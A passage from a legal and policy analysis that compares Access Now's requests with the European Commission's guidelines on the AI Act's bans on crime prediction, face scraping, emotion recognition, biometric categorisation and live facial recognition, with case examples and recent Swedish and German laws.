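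The guidelines do not address Access Now's request for independent approval before each use of the exception. The request had little support in the Act, which requires prior authorisation for the exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification but not for the exception to the crime prediction ban in Article 5(1)(d). The Commission discussed the burden of proof for social scoring but did not repeat the point for crime prediction.

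### ProKid, Top400 and ETIAS

ProKid is a Dutch police system introduced in 2011. According to Access Now, it predicts whether a child will appear in police records in connection with a crime, and its predictions led police to monitor children and refer families to youth care. Access Now asked the Commission to treat being recorded in this way as a proxy for offending. The Commission did not state this as a rule, but it describes a system that scores children partly by the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents, after which the police register and monitor them. It considers this system likely to fall under the ban.

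The example is close enough to ProKid to count the request as adopted in substance. ProKid itself may be harder to judge than the example. Access Now says that it also assessed the risk of reoffending, so some children presumably had offences on record. The police could argue that these offences are objective facts, but that argument would not apply to a child whose only link to crime is an older brother.

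Amsterdam's Top400 list raises the same problem with different data. Access Now says that the city used suspected involvement in crime alongside factors such as having changed primary school at least three times. The school changes are personal history with no direct link to an offence. An arrest can be verified, but it proves only that the police suspected someone. If an AI system produced the list and the suspicions had no evidence behind them, the list should fall under the ban.

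ETIAS is the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa. Access Now objects that the law behind it allows profiling by nationality, level of education and other characteristics to identify security, migration and health risks. The system might not count as AI if it only compares applications with indicators that officials have chosen. But the Commission calls the comparable screening of air passenger data an "advanced AI system".

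A greater difficulty is that ban (d) covers only predictions of criminal offences. A health risk is not an offence, and overstaying may be only an administrative offence, which the Commission excludes. Access Now wanted the ban to cover irregular migration wherever the law treats it as criminal. The Commission partly agreed, saying that "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law, so a member state cannot decide whether the ban applies by relabelling an offence. Ban (d) could therefore cover ETIAS profiles that predict serious crime, but often not those that predict overstaying. Human review of flagged applications would not by itself satisfy the exception, because the reviewer would also need facts linking the traveller to a crime.

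The exclusion of administrative offences also matters for welfare and tax. A tax authority that predicts criminal tax offences from dual nationality and number of children will normally breach ban (d). If it uses the same data to look for "irregularities", it may not breach the ban, even if its checks later uncover crimes. Ban (c) could still apply, but an objector would have to prove different things.

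Predictions about places are also outside ban (d), as the AI Office had proposed, so the police may use AI to decide which streets to patrol. But if a system uses a neighbourhood's crime rate to score a resident, the Commission treats the score as a prediction about that person. This prevents the police from avoiding the ban by turning a postcode into a personal risk score, although it does not help residents who face more stops because the police used AI to send more officers to their area.

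### The banks' case

CEPS reports that banks and payment companies asked for an explicit exemption from ban (d) for fraud detection, which they consider essential and which works by profiling customers' behaviour. Their concern was reasonable because EU data protection law defines profiling broadly enough to include analysing card payments, and fraud is a crime, so a literal reading of the ban could have covered ordinary fraud checks.

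The Commission gave Access Now most of what it wanted on the crime prediction ban in Article 5(1)(d). The ban does not cover a private company that profiles customers to protect its own business, as long as the purpose is not to predict a specific offence. It can apply when a company works for the police or has a legal duty to look for criminals, as banks do under money-laundering rules, but not to a bank that uses only the data specified in those rules and has people check the results.

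The exemption is broader than the banks' argument justifies. A bank should be free to act on objective signs of possible fraud, such as a card used in Lisbon and Helsinki within ten minutes, but not to treat customers as likely fraudsters because of their nationality. Under ban (c), the Commission requires fraud checks to use relevant data, which gives customers some protection. Under ban (d), however, a bank that scores people by nationality can say it was only protecting its own money, while a police force using the same score would need facts about a crime.

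## Facial databases, emotion recognition and biometric surveillance

The remaining four of the original bans concern faces, voices and bodies. Each depends on a distinction that a company or police force could exploit: targeted versus untargeted scraping, emotions versus physical states, inferring versus labelling, or live versus later identification. In its submission, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines on the Application of the Definition* (2024), Access Now asked the Commission to define these distinctions so that few systems would escape the bans. The Commission often agreed with Access Now about how police may use live facial recognition, but in the other three bans it left gaps that Access Now had warned about.

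### When scraping is targeted

Ban (e), on the untargeted scraping of faces, has no exceptions, so a great deal depends on the words "untargeted" and "database".

In the questionnaire, the AI Office wrote that the ban applies only to tools for untargeted scraping, but it did not explain when scraping is targeted. Access Now wanted scraping to count as targeted only if the people whose faces are collected are likely to have a link to a crime. Otherwise, it argued, someone could copy the faces of innocent people who appear in footage of a crime, or of everyone from a particular country, and call that targeting.

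The Commission rejected the crime test and instead treats scraping as targeted if the tool collects only images of specific individuals or of a "pre-defined group of persons", such as victims of trafficking. It was probably right to leave crime out, because ban (e) doesn't mention it and the test would have prevented a search for a missing hiker.

But "pre-defined group" is too loose. Everyone who attended a demonstration is a pre-defined group, and so is everyone from Morocco. The Commission does say that a company breaches the ban if it scrapes one group after another and ends up with the database it would have had by copying everything. That doesn't help the members of a single large group, the example Access Now gave. The Commission could have required the scraper to specify each person in advance.

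Access Now also asked the AI Office to delete its definition of a database as any collection of data organised for rapid search by a computer. It feared the definition would create a loophole for the face search companies Clearview AI and PimEyes, but did not explain how. The Commission kept the definition and broadened it, adding that a database can be temporary or decentralised and need not be used only for facial recognition.

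### Clearview AI and PimEyes

According to Access Now, both companies let users upload a photo of someone and compare it with a database of faces. The results may not include a name, but they can link to social media accounts that reveal it.

The Commission does not name Clearview, but its main example describes a very similar company, which scrapes faces from social media, converts them into mathematical representations and compares uploaded photos with them. A company that does this today breaches ban (e). It could avoid the ban by no longer adding faces, because the Commission leaves older databases to data protection law if nobody expands them through AI scraping.

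PimEyes could try a different defence, based on paragraph 233 of the guidelines. There the Commission describes a system that receives a picture and searches the internet for the same face, which it calls targeted scraping, and doubts that the matches form a "database". A face search engine could claim to work this way, so the loophole Access Now feared may exist after all, though not in the definition it wanted deleted.

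According to heise online's report *Study*, the information scientist Dirk Lewandowski found in a study for the organisation AlgorithmWatch that PimEyes stores images along with a template of each person's essential features, which makes searches faster and more accurate. If so, users search a collection that PimEyes has already built, and PimEyes should not be able to rely on paragraph 233. Access Now had argued that no system is targeted if its underlying data were gathered indiscriminately. The Commission partly adopted this position, since it prohibits the untargeted part of any system that combines targeted and untargeted searches.

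Enforcing the ban is harder. Biometric Update's *Police set facial recognition on collision course with AI Act in Germany* predicted that the ban would block PimEyes from the EU once it applied. But on 30 April 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb sued Hamburg's data protection authority for failing to act against PimEyes, according to MLex's *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes* (2026). Noyb says the authority considers PimEyes's practices illegal but has only written a letter, because the company seems to have its headquarters in Dubai. An authority enforcing the AI Act would face the same difficulty.

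The German government wants similar searches for its own authorities. Its bills would let the federal police forces and the migration office search social media with facial recognition, as Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition* reports. Officers currently have to search by hand, according to The Record's *German officials advance legislation that would expand law enforcement use*. After journalists used PimEyes to find Daniela Klette, a fugitive accused of terrorism with the Red Army Faction, a police union representative complained that investigators had no access to the tool.

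Such searches seem to need a stored database of other people's faces. According to Biometric Update's *Germany considers allowing face biometric web searches by police watchdog critical*, Lewandowski's study concluded that large-scale searches require one, and that the bills would therefore violate the Act. This objection applies even if each search targets one suspect, because somebody must first copy the faces of people whom the police do not suspect of anything.

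### Emotions and physical states

Access Now agreed with the AI Office's draft on ban (f) that fatigue is not an emotion. It added that software that detects a heart attack during an emergency call, or checks whether workers are wearing helmets, doesn't infer an emotion either. Such tools therefore don't justify a broad exception for medical and safety reasons. The Commission adopted this distinction and left fatigue detection and emergency call monitors outside the ban, though it doesn't mention helmets.

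Access Now's next request, that the safety exception cover only fatigue detection, contradicts this. If fatigue is not an emotion, fatigue detection never needs an exception, and the safety exception would cover nothing. Access Now may have wanted that result, since it calls emotion recognition pseudoscience. A court would be unlikely to accept it, because the legislators presumably meant the exception to have some effect. The Commission rejected the request and would let an employer measure anxiety in workers who handle dangerous machines or chemicals.

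The exception is otherwise narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on the exception to prevent theft. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and monitoring staff for burnout or depression does not qualify. Any use must also be strictly necessary, with no less intrusive alternative available.

The Commission did not say whether the exception covers aggression detection, which Access Now calls the most dangerous form of emotion recognition because of racial bias and the risk of encounters with police. The Commission does count inferring that a student is furious and about to become violent as emotion recognition, but a school could still argue that it needs such a system to prevent injuries. The best reply is that a system that mistakes loud students for violent ones would hardly meet the Commission's own test of necessity. In Recital 44, the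 legislators doubted that these systems work reliably across cultures and situations. But Access Now wanted a rule that would settle the matter before a school bought the system.

The Commission also allows a call centre to analyse its employees' emotions for personal training if the results don't reach the human resources department or affect their jobs. Access Now had not anticipated this permission. Ban (f) contains no exception for training, and employees would find it hard to check who sees the results.

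### HireVue and iBorderCTRL

HireVue sells software for video job interviews. Access Now says that large firms such as Goldman Sachs and Unilever used it, and that it discriminated against disabled people whose faces or voices differed from the norm. The Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace, so the software meets the workplace condition of ban (f). The ban does not require proof of harm, so the discrimination, though serious, doesn't help to establish a breach.

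It is unclear whether the software infers emotions from biometric data. The ban applies if it infers nervousness or enthusiasm from an applicant's face or voice, but not if it only analyses a transcript of the answers, because a transcript is not biometric data. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces, so Access Now's example may no longer describe the product. Personality scores are harder to judge because a trait like conscientiousness is not an emotion, but the Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude".

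The pilot project iBorderCTRL was meant to help border guards judge whether people travelling to the EU were telling the truth. Access Now argued that this was a workplace use because the guards would use it in their work. The wording of ban (f) could allow this reading, because it protects "a natural person" in the area of the workplace and doesn't say the person must work there.

On that reading, though, the ban would cover every shop, hospital and police station, because people work in all of them. The Commission looks instead at whose emotions the system infers. A call centre may track anger in its customers but not in its staff. iBorderCTRL falls outside the ban by this standard. Access Now is right that a traveller facing a border guard has no more power than an employee facing a manager. This is a good reason to amend the Act, but the Commission could not extend the ban to border control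 through guidelines.

Such a system would be high-risk instead, which offers little protection for now because the Digital Omnibus postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and law enforcement among the areas affected.

### Inferring and labelling

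Access Now wanted the list of sensitive characteristics in ban (g) to also cover ethnicity and gender identity, because inferring these could lead to inferences about race or sex life.

The Commission did not directly address whether the ban covers ethnicity or gender identity. It mentions ethnicity as something a system might estimate from a face, but adds that the ban applies only if all its conditions are met. The argument for including ethnicity is fairly good, since a system that sorts faces by ethnicity may hardly differ from one that sorts them by race. But the legislators chose only "race" here, whereas EU data protection law protects "racial or ethnic origin". The argument for including gender identity is weaker because gender identity is neither a sexual orientation nor a fact about someone's sex life.

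Access Now thought that the Act "clearly" confined the labelling exception to law enforcement, but the Commission rejected that reading. The Act's wording is ambiguous. It exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", and the last six words may apply only to categorising. Recital 30 supports the Commission's reading because it gives law enforcement as an example of where such sorting is useful.

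The broader exception also has a practical justification, because a company that wants to know whether its face recognition works equally well for Black and white people needs to know the race of the people in its test images. Access Now would have allowed filtering by labels already in a dataset, but not by labels inferred from the images. The Commission did not address this distinction, although it matters more than who may use the exception. Software that labels an unlabelled photo "Black" has inferred a race, and a company could describe almost any such inference as labelling.

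Access Now gives the example of DeepFace, a software library that predicts race from photos. It is difficult to classify because whether the ban applies depends on how the library is used. An employer who used it to sort applicants by race would breach the ban, but a developer who used the same function to check whether a set of photos was racially balanced could probably rely on the exception.

### Dialect recognition in asylum cases

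According to Access Now, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees checks where asylum applicants come from with software that analyses a recording of their voice and assigns them to a country of origin. Access Now considers this use prohibited because country of origin reveals ethnicity, which it says should count as race.

Ban (g) probably does not cover dialect recognition. The system meets several of the ban's conditions, since the Commission counts voices as biometric data and the office assesses applicants individually. But people of different ethnic groups can grow up in the same city and speak the same dialect, so the software can correctly identify someone's origin without revealing their ethnicity. The Commission also requires that inferring a listed characteristic be the system's objective. Its closest example of a prohibited system claims to deduce race from a voice,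 and the Commission would not prohibit analysing crime victims' DNA to find their origin.

Access Now also says that the system violates the presumption of innocence, but that principle protects people accused of crimes, not asylum applicants. It would do better to ask how often the software is wrong and whether officials trust it too much, because a false result could make a truthful applicant appear to be lying.

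### Live facial recognition

The exceptions to ban (h) allow real-time identification by or for the police in public spaces, where strictly necessary, for three purposes:

1. Searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. Finding suspects or offenders in connection with 16 listed types of crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

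An exception applies only in a member state that has passed a law allowing it. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start using the system before they request approval, but must make the request within 24 hours. If it is rejected, they must stop and delete the data. They must notify regulators of each use. They cannot make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

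| Access Now's request | The Commission's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Posters should not make passers-by "actively involved" | People must step consciously in front of the camera | Adopted |
| Matching people against a database should not count as authentication | Authentication means checking a claimed identity, but entry gates that search a database can still escape the ban | Partly adopted |
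| A delay should be "significant" only after 24 hours | It is significant once the person has probably left | Rejected |
| Police should have no permanent infrastructure | They may install cameras but need approval for each use | Rejected |
| Police should have signs that the person is at the location | They need reasons to expect the person there | Adopted |
| A raised alert level should not count as an imminent threat | The threat must be concrete, whatever the national alert level | Adopted |

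In one of the Commission's examples on authentication, a nuclear plant refuses someone entry after a face scan, and the system then compares the face with a watchlist of terrorists. The Commission places this outside the ban because the person approached the camera voluntarily. This is odd, because agreeing to an entry check does not mean agreeing to be checked against a terrorist watchlist.

The dispute over 24 hours matters because identification after a significant delay falls outside ban (h). The Commission's test is hard to apply in busy places. A passenger may leave a metro platform within two minutes, so police could argue that a search three minutes later is no longer "real-time". The Commission says that a short delay should not allow police to evade the ban, but it sets no minimum delay.

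Access Now's 24-hour rule would be clearer. Police could still identify a murderer on the same evening by using the third exception with a judge's approval, but they could not identify a burglar that evening, because ordinary burglary is not a listed crime. However, 24 hours is a long time to call "real-time", and the Act gives no support for that number. A limit of a few hours would have been easier to defend.

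The Commission had little choice but to treat permanent cameras as not covered by ban (h), which prohibits only the use of facial recognition. It takes this position even on cameras outside places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT people. Passers-by cannot tell whether facial recognition is switched on, so some may stay away even when it is off, which is one of the harms the legislators wanted to prevent.

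### The case for the exceptions

According to heise online's *Police & activists support banning facial recognition*, the European Parliament first wanted a general ban on biometric mass surveillance, but the member states opposed it. The exceptions are part of the resulting compromise.

Live facial recognition is easiest to justify when a child has been kidnapped. The police have a photo, the kidnapper may be moving the child by car, and officers cannot watch every camera. In Sweden, gang shootings killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 in three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. A government can reasonably want a faster way to find a known gunman. The technology might not have prevented these shootings, though, because it cannot find an attacker whom the police have not yet identified as a threat.

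Access Now argues that real-time identification is never necessary and proportionate, citing a decision by Italy's data protection authority that a police system called SARI would amount to mass surveillance. Access Now is right that the system scans everyone who walks past, even when the police want only one person. But "never" is hard to defend when police are searching for one kidnapped child in a small area for a few hours. The argument is much stronger against a general watchlist. The Commission agrees on that point and says that police may not scan a festival crowd in the hope of finding wanted criminals.

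### New laws in Sweden and Germany

Sweden's law on real-time facial recognition took effect on 1 July 2026. It largely follows the Act's three exceptions, but the police can get a permit from "a prosecutor or court", according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. Allowing prosecutors to issue permits may conflict with the Act. In a 2021 case about access to communications data, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor involved in the investigation was not independent, and the Commission suggests the same reasoning may apply here. A permit from the prosecutor in charge of a case could therefore be challenged.

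The parliament's summary also mentions crimes punishable by four years in prison, but not the Act's list of 16 crimes. If the law itself omits the list, it is too broad, because a serious fraud could meet the four-year threshold without being a listed crime.

taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reports that the Bundestag voted in July 2026 to let Germany's federal police use real-time facial recognition at railway stations and other places in "special danger situations". According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026), the Bundestag had to vote again on 25 September to reach the required absolute majority, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, then approved the law. DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) reports that experts warn of constitutional challenges. The AI Act also bars the police from scanning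 a station merely because they consider it dangerous, however broadly German courts interpret "special danger situations".
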